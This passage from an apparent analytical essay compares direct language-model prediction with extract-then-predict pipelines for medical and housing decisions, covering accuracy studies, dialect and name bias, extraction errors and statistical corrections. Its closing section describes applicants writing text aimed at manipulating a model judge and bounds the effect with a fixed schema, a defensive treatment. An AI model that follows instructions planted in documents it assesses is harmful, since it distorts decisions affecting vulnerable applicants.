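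The hospital loses accuracy but gets a list of weights, some of which are puzzling. Twins, a previous caesarean and an earlier haemorrhage all raised the predicted risk of heavy blood loss, as a midwife would expect. "Preexisting diabetes" also raised it, but "type 2 diabetes" and bleeding during the pregnancy lowered it. When features overlap, a regression can split their effect in ways that make no sense for either feature alone. The model has 47 statistically significant features, so a doctor would struggle to explain a score from the weights.

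### Twenty-three questions instead of one

Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, found the opposite for depression. They used transcripts of interviews with a virtual interviewer to predict each participant's score on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that rates eight symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 24.

Llama 3.1 70B answered 23 questions about each transcript, one at a time, on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight questions covered the symptoms in the questionnaire, five covered how the person used language, and ten covered habits of thought such as expecting the worst. A linear regression fitted to 140 people converted the answers into a predicted total. For direct prediction, Llama answered a single question about how severe the symptoms were. Lee and colleagues fitted a second regression to the same 140 people to convert this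 rating to the questionnaire's scale.

| Method | Mean error, first test group (46 people) | Mean error, second test group (86 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 depression questions | 2.91 | 2.86 |
| One question about severity | 3.51 | 3.87 |
| Ten unrelated questions, on topics such as music and food | 5.12 | 5.45 |

Both approaches used the same labels, but the direct approach could learn little from them because a regression on one rating per person can only rescale and shift that rating.

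The lead on the first group is fragile. When Lee and colleagues reworded the prompt for the 23 questions, the error rose from 2.91 to 3.22, about halfway to the direct method's 3.51. When they let the model's answers vary at random, the error ranged from 2.85 to 3.45 over ten runs. The lead on the second group is more convincing because none of these changes raised the error above 3.59.

Extraction had an unusual advantage here because the outcome was the sum of eight answers. With only the eight symptom questions, the error on the first group was 2.97, so the other 15 questions added almost nothing for that group. Most of the benefit seems to come from having the model fill in the questionnaire item by item. Haemorrhage and housing urgency have no such predefined set of items.

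A direct model could also go through the eight symptoms in its reasoning before it gave a total. Lee and colleagues compare their method to step-by-step reasoning. If this made the direct model as accurate as their method, the advantage would come from breaking the question into parts, and the separate regression would matter less. Asking a single question about severity doesn't test this.

A system that uses extraction can also succeed mostly for other reasons. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection*, won a competition to identify adolescents at risk of suicide from recordings of their speech. They used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to extract five yes/no features from what each person said about handling distress: self-harm, pressure from family or friends, social support, unhealthy ways of coping, and exercise.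 A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted the risk from these five features.

The winning system was right 74% of the time on a dataset where half of the participants were at risk. It used a vote that included both the five features and classifiers trained on embeddings of the sound and the text. The five features alone gave 65% accuracy in cross-validation, slightly better than any of those classifiers alone. Gao and colleagues did not compare the features with a direct verdict from DeepSeek R1, so we can't tell from their results whether restricting the model helped.

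### Missed cases and false alarms in ClaMPAPP

The largest gap in favour of extraction comes from ClaMPAPP, a system for children with suspected appendicitis. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read a note about each child and fill in 36 features, such as temperature and the width of the appendix on ultrasound. A validation step changed impossible values to "missing". A boosted-tree model, trained on data from 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, then made the prediction.

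The two researchers tested the system on 202 other children from Regensburg and 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf. Six language models read the same notes and answered yes or no directly. The table shows how many mistakes they made. Balanced accuracy, calculated here from the published counts, is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Regensburg: missed (of 86) | False alarms (of 116) | Balanced accuracy | Düsseldorf: missed (of 230) | False alarms (of 71) | Balanced accuracy |
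|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 2 | 28 | 0.87 | 15 | 43 | 0.66 |
| o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 0.77 | 67 | 16 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 0.75 | 78 | 10 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 0.68 | 76 | 13 | 0.74 |
| MedGemma 4B | 40 | 13 | 0.71 | 89 | 17 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 47 | 0.68 | 57 | 31 | 0.66 |
| OASST-Pythia 12B | 1 | 113 | 0.51 | 18 | 63 | 0.52 |

ClaMPAPP missed far fewer ill children than any direct model except OASST-Pythia, an old chat model that classified nearly every child as ill. But ClaMPAPP's classifier was trained on 580 labelled cases, while the direct models were given none. The comparison is therefore unfair, and it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

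The row for Llama 3.1 8B is somewhat useful here, because ClaMPAPP used the same model for extraction. Adding the trained classifier raised balanced accuracy from 0.68 to 0.87 in Regensburg, but in Düsseldorf ClaMPAPP scored the same as Llama alone. The classifier's training at one hospital did not help it separate ill children from healthy ones at the other, and mainly made the system more likely to predict appendicitis.

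Diagnosing appendicitis more readily can still be worthwhile. In Düsseldorf, ClaMPAPP caught 63 more cases than GPT-5.5 and raised 33 more false alarms. Missing appendicitis can lead to a burst appendix and sepsis, so most surgeons would probably accept one extra false alarm for every two extra cases caught. But three quarters of those children had appendicitis. If only 100 of 1,000 children had it, the same error rates would mean about 27 more cases caught and 418 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra case.

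High prevalence also makes the Düsseldorf accuracy figures misleading. Bateni and Abdolali emphasize that ClaMPAPP was right 81% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 71%, but calling every child ill would have been right 76% of the time.

The direct models answered only yes or no, so nobody could adjust their thresholds to match ClaMPAPP's. Kuo and colleagues' intensive-care study showed that changing the threshold or the prompt can greatly change the balance between missed cases and false alarms. A fairer test would collect a probability from each direct model and compare the methods at the same specificity.

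### Problems with the appendicitis data

One of ClaMPAPP's 36 features is the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives. Children who have an operation are likely to stay longer than children who go home with a stomach ache, so this feature partly reveals the diagnosis. The notes probably included it too, because their template covered every available variable, but only the trained classifier could learn how strongly it predicted appendicitis in Regensburg. The Regensburg results therefore probably overstate the classifier's accuracy. Repeating the test without this feature would show whether they do.

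The notes were also artificial. Both hospitals had released tables of data, so the researchers inserted the values into a template and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the result as a patient's own account. These notes mention each feature in words close to its name, so extracting features from them is much easier than from notes that use a doctor's abbreviations.

The rewriting introduced some mistakes. Bateni and Abdolali checked about 790 facts in 41 notes and found errors in roughly 3%. One of their published examples reports "7.7 white blood cells per microliter", when a healthy child has several thousand. An extractor can copy the 7.7, and the classifier will treat it as normal because its training data recorded counts in thousands, whereas a direct model has to interpret the absurd count as written.

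The Düsseldorf row needs checking. Before testing the whole system, Bateni and Abdolali compared several classifiers on the original tables. One of them, LightGBM, has the same four counts for Düsseldorf as ClaMPAPP, including 15 missed cases and 43 false alarms. But ClaMPAPP uses XGBoost, which missed 19 cases and raised 38 false alarms in that earlier test. The match could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. With XGBoost's earlier counts, ClaMPAPP's balanced accuracy would be 0.69, still well below GPT-5.5's 0.76.

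### The same facts in a different order

Bateni and Abdolali also swapped the two halves of each note's template and had Llama rewrite it again. The facts stayed almost the same, so a reliable system should have given almost the same answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the swap.

| Method | Regensburg: original | Swapped | Düsseldorf: original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
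| ClaMPAPP | 85.1 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 76.4 |
| o3-pro | 75.2 | 51.5 | 72.4 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8 | 62.4 | 70.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 | 58.4 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.8 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 | 47.5 | 70.8 | 72.1 |

In Regensburg, the swap badly hurt all five direct models in the table, while ClaMPAPP lost about four points. Bateni and Abdolali conclude that extraction makes the system more robust. In Düsseldorf, however, every direct model improved, and GPT-5.5's missed cases fell from 78 to 41. ClaMPAPP also lost four points there, falling behind GPT-5.5 and o3-pro, and cleared only 17 of the 71 healthy children after the swap.

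These results are strong evidence that direct verdicts can be unstable, since reordering the facts should not halve the number of missed cases. They don't show that the original order was better or that the trained classifier always performs better. The second rewriting also changed the wording, so the order may not explain the whole effect.

### A trained classifier can be badly calibrated too

ClaMPAPP ranked the Regensburg children almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, but its probabilities were far too high. According to the published calibration figures, fewer than 40% of the children with a predicted probability of 90% would have had appendicitis. These high probabilities partly explain why the system missed so few cases and raised so many false alarms.

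In Düsseldorf the AUROC was 0.80, and the predicted probabilities were too extreme. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.51, so the predicted log-odds were spread about twice as widely as they should have been. Bateni and Abdolali corrected the probabilities in both hospitals with a simple logistic formula, but they fitted and tested it on the same children, so the correction may work less well on new patients.

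### When there are only a few labelled cases

An office that is just starting to keep records may have 20 labelled cases, not 580. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested this situation with three sets of hospital data, predicting death from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and the type of leukaemia. Five conventional algorithms trained on 10, 20 or 50 labelled patients, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B received the same patients as examples in the prompt.

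On average, the language models predicted better than the conventional algorithms when there were fewer than 50 labelled patients. With 10 patients, they reached about the same AUROC as the conventional algorithms did with 50. Their performance also depended much less on which patients were in the sample. The patients' data were already in tables, so the experiment tested only how well each method combined features.

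The language models' advantage came from medical knowledge. When Bigan and Dufour replaced names such as "lactic acid" with codes such as "C11" and removed the rest of the context, the language models did no better than the conventional algorithms. Their probabilities were poor at first, almost all of them close to 0 or 1. After Bigan and Dufour recalibrated them on the same few patients, they were about as accurate as the probabilities from the best conventional algorithms, which had not been recalibrated.

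This supports direct prediction when data are scarce, but the comparison did not include a hand-written scorecard. The five conventional algorithms had to learn from ten patients whether low blood pressure is a good or a bad sign, which a doctor writing a scorecard already knows. Dawes's results suggest that a formula with equal weights and sensible plus or minus signs can do well without any labelled cases. An office with 20 past letters should probably compare the language model with a hand-written scorecard before it gives up on a fixed rule.

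### Direct prediction without any labels

Direct prediction can also do well with no labelled cases. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 large language models with older kinds of model on hospital data. In one task, the models read notes from a patient's first 24 hours in hospital and predicted whether the patient would die there. Without any labelled cases, DeepSeek R1 reached an AUROC of 0.91 and GPT-5 reached 0.90. GatorTron, a smaller medical language model that the team had fine-tuned on thousands of labelled notes, reached 0.88.

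The test set contained only 200 patients, of whom 20 died, so a difference of 0.03 could be due to chance. Still, models that had not been trained for the task roughly matched a specialist trained on thousands of labelled cases, so the older comparisons that favoured small trained classifiers on text may no longer be a good guide.

Higher figures from the same benchmark deserve less attention. DeepSeek V3.1 reached 0.98 when given discharge summaries, but doctors write those after they know whether the patient survived. Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "deceased" but acknowledge that the summaries still reveal the outcome.

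On structured records, a specialized model with the full training set still did better than GPT-4o with its best prompt, reaching an AUROC of 0.94 for deaths in hospital compared with 0.86. With only ten labelled cases, the best conventional model reached 0.80. These results agree with Bigan and Dufour's, although neither study tested a system that extracts features from text.

The errors that expert reviewers examined in ClinicRealm point mostly to problems with reading, which extract-then-predict would still have. In 60 false alarms, the reviewers found invented or incorrect facts in 28% and flawed logic in none. Zhu and colleagues write that when the language models missed a death or readmission, they had found the right risk factors but underestimated their combined weight. That would support the main argument for extraction, because it would make the models good at reading and poor at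 weighing, like Meehl's experts. But the reviewers examined only one missed case.

### How reading errors reach the prediction

Extraction errors make a feature less reliable, even if the rule that combines the features is perfect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 letters mention an eviction notice, and the model finds 90% of these notices but wrongly reports a notice in 5% of the other letters. It then records 220 notices, of which 180 are real, and misses 20. If a rarer fact, such as a threat of violence, appears in only 20 of the 1,000 letters, the same error rates produce 67 reported threats, of which 18 are real.

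| | Eviction notice | Threat of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with the fact | 200 | 20 |
| Found | 180 | 18 |
| Wrongly reported | 40 | 49 |
| Share of all letters read correctly | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Share of reported facts that are real | 82% | 27% |
| Share of predictive value that survives | 79% | 27% |

The last row comes from a formula in which a is the share of "yes" records that are right and b is the share of "no" records that are right. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the difference in outcomes between letters recorded "yes" and "no" is the true difference multiplied by a + b − 1. For example, if 60% of letters with an eviction notice are urgent and 20% of the others are, the true difference is 40 percentage points. When a + b − 1 is 0.79, the difference after extraction is 0.79 × 40, or about 32 points.

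Nearly three quarters of the difference disappears for the rare fact, even though the model reads 95% of letters correctly. Rare facts are often the most serious ones in sensitive classification, so average accuracy can make an extractor look safer than it is. An office should count false reports of rare features separately and, if there are few enough reports of these features, have staff check each one.

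*Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, a study at a Dutch hospital, traced such errors through to a diagnosis. Schipper, Belgers and colleagues already had a model that predicts appendicitis from 16 signs and symptoms, along with vital signs and admission data. They had trained it on features that researchers had extracted by hand. They then had Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model, extract the 16 features from emergency-department reports, first with a plain prompt and then with an improved one. Two emergency physicians did the same task.

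The first two columns of the table compare the extracted features with the researchers' own readings of 236 reports. The last column shows how well the appendicitis model ranked 68 of the patients using each set of features.

| Who extracted the features | Accuracy | Sensitivity | AUROC for appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain prompt | 0.910 | 0.810 | 0.871 |
| Qwen, improved prompt | 0.929 | 0.859 | 0.911 |
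| First physician | 0.961 | 0.859 | 0.917 |
| Second physician | 0.951 | 0.793 | 0.924 |

The improved prompt raised extraction accuracy by only two percentage points, but the AUROC rose by 0.04. Part of the improvement came from explaining the hospital's shorthand, such as "N+" for nausea. Accuracy on nausea rose from 0.82 to 0.94. The size of the effect on the AUROC is uncertain because there were only 68 patients. By a standard formula, chance alone could move each AUROC by about 0.07 in either direction, though comparing them is somewhat more reliable because all four rows cover the same patients.

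The appendicitis model did almost as well with Qwen's features as with the physicians', even though Qwen extracted some of them poorly. Even with the improved prompt, Qwen was right only 67% of the time about whether the pain had started suddenly or gradually, compared with 96% and 98% for the physicians. In the examples that Schipper and colleagues reviewed, Qwen had guessed when the report did not say. These errors probably had little effect because the appendicitis model relied mostly on other features.

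With a physician's readings instead of Qwen's, the AUROC was 0.92, so a much stronger language model would probably add about 0.01. After that, the hospital could improve the system only by changing the features or the combining rule. Direct prediction doesn't have this limit, because a stronger model could in principle keep finding more useful information in the same report.

ClaMPAPP provides a second, rougher measurement. In Regensburg, its classifier missed one case and raised 20 false alarms when given the original table, compared with two cases and 28 false alarms when given features extracted from the notes. The loss in accuracy would probably be larger with real notes.

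Narrow questions keep these losses small. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer ten yes/no questions about each of 100 patients with scarred or inflamed lungs. Seven models were about as accurate as three specialists, who were right 96.2% of the time. The specialists had an advantage, because the answers counted as correct were the ones they later agreed on. When two of the best models had to choose the type of lung disease from a list, they were right only 91% and 88% of the time.

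Simple versions of those yes/no questions did poorly with GPT-4o on ten practice notes, so a specialist added rules about what counted as a "yes" and revised the questions three to five times. The final question about hospital stays, for example, lists the reasons that count and excludes emergency-room visits. Chen and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and current ones may need less help with wording, but someone would still have to decide whether an emergency-room visit counts.

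### Where the gaps come from

The table lists the comparisons in which a language model both extracted features and gave direct verdicts, including two from Butler and colleagues' study of revised features.

| Task | Labelled cases, direct prediction | Labelled cases, extraction | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage after birth | 15,399 | 15,399 | Direct, by 0.01–0.04 AUROC |
| Depression score | 140 | 140 | Extraction, by 0.6 and 1.0 points |
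| Appendicitis, same hospital | None | 580 | Extraction, by a wide margin |
| Appendicitis, other hospital | None | 580 from the first hospital | Depends on the measure and the direct model |
| Credit risk | None | Hundreds | Extraction, by 18 percentage points |
| News topic | None | Hundreds | Direct, by 8 percentage points |

Extraction did best against direct classification in comparisons where only the extraction side had labels. In the two studies where both sides had the same labels, each method did better once, and the differences were modest. Two studies are too few to show which method usually does better, but they cast doubt on the largest claims for extraction, since nobody has shown that gaps like the one in Regensburg would remain if the direct model had also learned from the labelled cases.

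Training on labels doesn't guarantee that a system will do better than a direct model, either. In the news test, the direct model did better without any labels. In Düsseldorf, where the labels came from another hospital, three of the direct models had clearly better balanced accuracy than the trained system.

The type of outcome also seems to matter. Extraction did well on the depression score, where a short list of features covers nearly everything in the outcome. It lost some accuracy on haemorrhage, where long notes may contain many weak clues that nobody thought to list. Housing urgency is probably somewhere in between. If a published scorecard defines the category, as in Vera Zúñiga's tests, the combining step requires no learning, and restricting the model need not reduce accuracy.

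An office can measure the cost of restriction on its own cases. Suppose the housing office has 400 past letters with known outcomes. It can set aside 150 for testing and use the other 250 to compare four systems:

- direct prediction with no labelled letters
- direct prediction with the 250 labelled letters, either as examples in the prompt or for fine-tuning
- extracted features with equal weights
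- extracted features with weights fitted to the 250 letters

Comparing the second and fourth systems shows how much restricting the model lowers or raises accuracy. Comparing the first and second shows how much the labels help a direct model, which the appendicitis study did not test. With only 150 test letters, the office could detect a large difference but not one as small as the gap for haemorrhage.

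The trained direct model is useful even if the office never uses it to decide a case. Woo and colleagues included theirs as a benchmark for how much accuracy was possible from the notes. Staff can read the letters that the direct model got right and the extraction system got wrong, and look for features missing from the schema. If many of them mention a disability, for instance, the office can add a feature for it and run the comparison again.

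## Does restriction make decisions fairer or harder to manipulate?

An office might accept a slightly less accurate ranking in exchange for benefits such as equal treatment of different groups or protection against letters written to influence the model. In extract-then-predict, the combining rule receives only a few named values, so a surname or a turn of phrase can't affect it directly. But the language model still reads the whole letter, so bias and manipulation can affect the values it extracts.

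### Names and stated groups

The usual test for bias gives a model two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to invite job applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applications, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically White name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant difference. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, which ClaMPAPP uses to extract features.

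In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, at least as much as any group difference they measured. But the rankings of borrowers and patients were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

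Results for pain treatment are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) compared how 17 models treated patients of different races and sexes. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

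Other facts about a person can still change a verdict. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use changed patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that their clinical recommendations varied with stated sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. One model, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

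The claim that language models penalize minority names is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023 and is no longer a good reason by itself to restrict a model.

### Dialect

The evidence of bias against dialects is better. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models associated the African American English versions with worse traits, even though they described African Americans fairly positively when race was stated. The prejudice remained in larger models and after training on human feedback.

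Abdullah and Orji applied the method to housing in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026). They put 260 statements, each in four varieties of English, into prompts about choosing a tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured how likely ten open models were to continue with positive and negative adjectives. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English in the tenant prompts, so the models were not simply penalizing Nigerians. The experiment measured associations rather than decisions. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers checked them.

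Comparing texts directly can make the bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. When DeepSeek-V3 saw a tweet in both dialects together, the average gap between its ratings of the dialects was about 52% larger than when it rated the two versions separately. An office that asks a model to rank letters is asking for this kind of comparison. But all three models are now old, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not include dialect in their tests of newer ones.

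### What a schema keeps out

If the model extracts the same values from a letter in Nigerian Pidgin and a letter in standard English, the housing rule can't penalize the dialect.

Removing names and other identifying details from the letter before a model judges it directly is a weaker protection. Young and Matthews cite research in which nine open models could infer applicants' identities from the prose of anonymized résumés. The effect of hiding demographic information can also vary unexpectedly between datasets. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) reports how often Llama 3.1 8B predicted a high risk for different groups. In one dataset, hiding demographics reduced the gap between Black patients and others from 9 percentage points to 1. In another, the rate for Black patients went from 4 points above the rate for others to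 12 points below it.

A schema protects people only if the extracted values don't depend on the writer's identity. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* reports that adding descriptions of race and gender to sentences about patients' lives changed some of the social facts that both ChatGPT and smaller fine-tuned models extracted. The test was too small to show whether this affected some groups more than others. In research on business strategy, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that signs of prestige shifted models' annotations by 12–13 points, about as much as an ambiguous definition did.

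Clear criteria probably help. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of hiring in India, models rarely produced names associated with disadvantaged castes when they invented workers for various occupations. When the same models compared applicants with a clear job description, they showed little or no bias on average. "Does the letter mention a formal eviction notice?" likewise leaves less room for prejudice than "Does this tenant seem reliable?" In *SocialLM* (2025), which had models rate conversations between patients and medical staff, Llama's ratings differed substantially by race for six signals, including how irritated and how dominant the patient was. The other two models showed no such disparities. (The next part discusses features that are really judgments.)

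An office can test its schema by rewriting a few hundred letters in another dialect or with other names, then comparing the extracted values field by field.

### Bias that the combining rule can still contain

Some features are more common in certain groups, so a rule can treat groups differently without taking ethnicity as an input. *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* used a language model to extract social circumstances from the records of people who needed a liver transplant. These circumstances explained a substantial part of the difference between Asian patients and others in how often they were placed on the waiting list. A rule trained on such features could reproduce much of that difference. Whether that would be acceptable depends on whether circumstances such as a lack of support at home are legitimate reasons to refuse a transplant.

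Past decisions are another source of bias. Suppose most letters about unsafe dwellings came from one estate whose residents housing staff tended to disbelieve. Staff marked 30% of these letters as urgent, but inspectors later found that 60% were. The odds are 0.43 at 30% and 1.5 at 60%, so staff decisions understate the log-odds of urgency by ln(1.5 / 0.43), or about 1.25. A regression trained on those decisions would give "unsafe dwelling" a weight near zero instead of 1.2. Staff could easily miss the error because the feature would simply look unimportant. The office can avoid this particular error by training on the inspectors' findings.

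The source text may also be unfair. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* cites studies in which stigmatizing language in medical notes varied with patients' race and ethnicity. An accurate extractor would copy the judgments in that language into the data. *Natural language processing-driven knowledge graphs for transformative public health intelligence* recommends schemas that separate observations from interpretations. For example, "the patient shouted at a nurse" and "the patient is aggressive" would go in different fields, so the designers could leave the interpretation out of the decision rule.

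### When the model misses more facts for one group

Even a fair rule produces unfair results if its inputs are less accurate for some people. Suppose the extractor finds 95% of genuine eviction notices in letters from group A but only 80% in letters from group B, perhaps because group B more often writes in a dialect. Take 100 letters from each group that mention both an eviction notice and a child, and assume the model always finds the child:

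| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction notice found, probability 0.62 | 95 | 80 |
| Eviction notice missed, probability 0.27 | 5 | 20 |
| Average probability | 0.60 | 0.55 |

All 200 families are in the same situation, but four times as many from group B fall below the 0.5 threshold. The average probabilities differ by only 0.05, so an office comparing averages could easily overlook the problem. It is also hard to see in overall accuracy. If group B sends one in five of the letters with eviction notices, the extractor still finds 92% of all notices.

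To find the gap, staff need letters from each group that they have confirmed contain a notice. With 100 letters per group, the office could measure the 15-point difference to within about 9 points either way. With 20 per group, the margin would be about 20 points, and the office might well see no difference. The office also has to know who belongs to which group, and many offices don't record that.

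Such differences occur in practice. In *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies*, the rates at which software missed substance use and cancer diagnoses were both associated with patients' race. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that email assistants performed worse with dialect on three benchmarks, even when they had retrieved the right evidence. That test used as many dialect features as possible, so ordinary letters should cause less trouble. Dialect did no harm in another test. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) predicted that a classification model called Jev would give less reliable probabilities on Indian English, but its calibration error there was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven similar tasks.

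Larger models may narrow the performance gaps between racial groups. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, Llama 3.3 70B extracted symptoms about equally well for all racial groups, while a 3B model had an F1 score of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. Some groups were very small.

A system can also perform equally across groups by performing poorly for all of them. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared social needs extracted from medical notes with 414 patients' answers to a confidential survey. The system, a fine-tuned model older than today's large language models, identified none of the 22 patients with unstable housing and none of the 53 without reliable transport. Its agreement with the survey was broadly similar across race, sex and age.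 Only 4 of the 60 misses that the team reviewed were clearly extraction failures. In many of the others, patients had given the hospital a different answer or the available notes were too short, and a better extractor can't recover information that patients never gave.

### How uneven errors distort the weights

Extraction errors also affect the combining rule when an office estimates the rule's weights from extracted data. If a model rates every letter one point too high on some scale, the estimated weight hardly changes, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* illustrates with simulated data. Errors distort the weight more when they depend on who wrote the letter or on what happened afterwards.

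*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulates a study of whether a new drug causes more side effects than an older one. A model reads 10,000 patients' notes and records who had a side effect. The drug's true effect on the log-odds of a side effect is 1.0.

| The model's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed side effects of the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
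| Mostly missed side effects of the old drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second model is much more accurate than the first but gives a worse estimate. The second and third are almost equally accurate, yet one makes the drug look far safer than the other does.

Yang and Wang found similar problems in real data. They had eight language models grade essays from a trial of a school reading programme. The programme's effect was 0.44 based on human grades, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 based on the models' grades.

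### Correcting the estimates with a checked sample

An office can correct such errors if staff read a random sample of letters themselves. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two related methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Both combine the model's values for all N letters with staff readings of n randomly chosen ones. For an average, the basic formula is:

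corrected average = (average of the model's values over all N letters) + (average of staff value − model value over the n checked letters)

Suppose there are 1,000 letters from each of two groups, and 200 in each set contain an eviction notice. The model finds 190 of the notices in group A and 160 in group B, with no false positives, so group B appears to receive fewer notices. Staff then check 200 random letters from each group and find that the model missed 2 notices in group A's sample and 8 in group B's. Adding these missed notices, 1% of group A's sample and 4% of group B's, raises the estimated shares from 19% and 16% to 20% for both groups. For group B, sampling error could move the corrected share by about three percentage points either way.

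The same idea works for the weights in a logistic regression. Write x̂ for the extracted features of a letter, x for the features that staff recorded, y for the known outcome (1 for urgent and 0 for not urgent), and p(x) for the probability under the weights being estimated. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that make the average of x̂(y − p(x̂)) equal to zero. The corrected version solves:

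(1/N) Σ x̂(y − p(x̂)) + (1/n) Σ [x(y − p(x)) − x̂(y − p(x̂))] = 0

The first sum covers all letters and the second covers only the checked ones. Staff pick the checked letters at random, so the second term estimates how far extraction errors have shifted the first. The office needs accurate staff readings and a sample large enough to contain the errors, but it doesn't need to know in which group the errors are more common.

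Staff can also check some kinds of letter more often than others, provided they set the probabilities in advance. If they check one group's letters with probability 0.4 and the rest with probability 0.2, each checked letter counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times in the first group and 1/0.2 = 5 times in the rest. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses a similar approach to focus human effort on cases where the model is likely to be wrong.

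These methods correct estimates about many letters, but they don't correct individual records. A parent in group B whose eviction notice the model missed is still recorded as having none until someone finds the notice. Corrected weights show how much a real eviction notice matters, which is useful for an audit or a public debate about the rule. But weights fitted to the extractor's own values may predict better on average when scoring letters that nobody has checked.

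### How much the choice of model and prompt matters

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often annotation errors lead to false conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies, then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Many of these were about differences between groups, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. The conclusions differed from those based on human labels about 31% of the time with the best models then available, and about half the time with small models.

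Baumann and colleagues showed that someone who wanted a statistically significant result could get one for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect, by choosing among the models and a few wordings of the prompt. An office could mislead itself in the same way if it kept rewording its prompt until a favourite feature predicted urgency. It should settle on a prompt by comparing extracted values with staff readings, before anyone looks at the outcomes.

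Human labels gave the best protection against false findings. Analyses using only 100 human labels produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives to the intended level, but they increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. A housing office with few checked letters may therefore miss a real difference between groups, so a corrected result of "no significant difference" wouldn't prove that its system is fair.

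### Text written to influence the model

An applicant, landlord or relative with a strong interest in how a case is classified may write text that addresses the model instead of the staff. Language models can't reliably separate their instructions from the documents they process. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), labels and warnings in the prompt help but don't make this separation reliable. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found significant vulnerabilities in systems where a language model gives the verdict.

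With a fixed schema, such text can only change the values of listed features, so the weights limit its effect just as they limit the effect of a reading error. In the housing rule, one false value raises the log-odds by at most 1.5, and three raise them by at most 3.7. The table shows the highest probability that someone could reach by adding false facts:

| True facts in the letter | Correct probability | With one false fact | With two false facts |
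|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Unsafe dwelling | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Eviction notice | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

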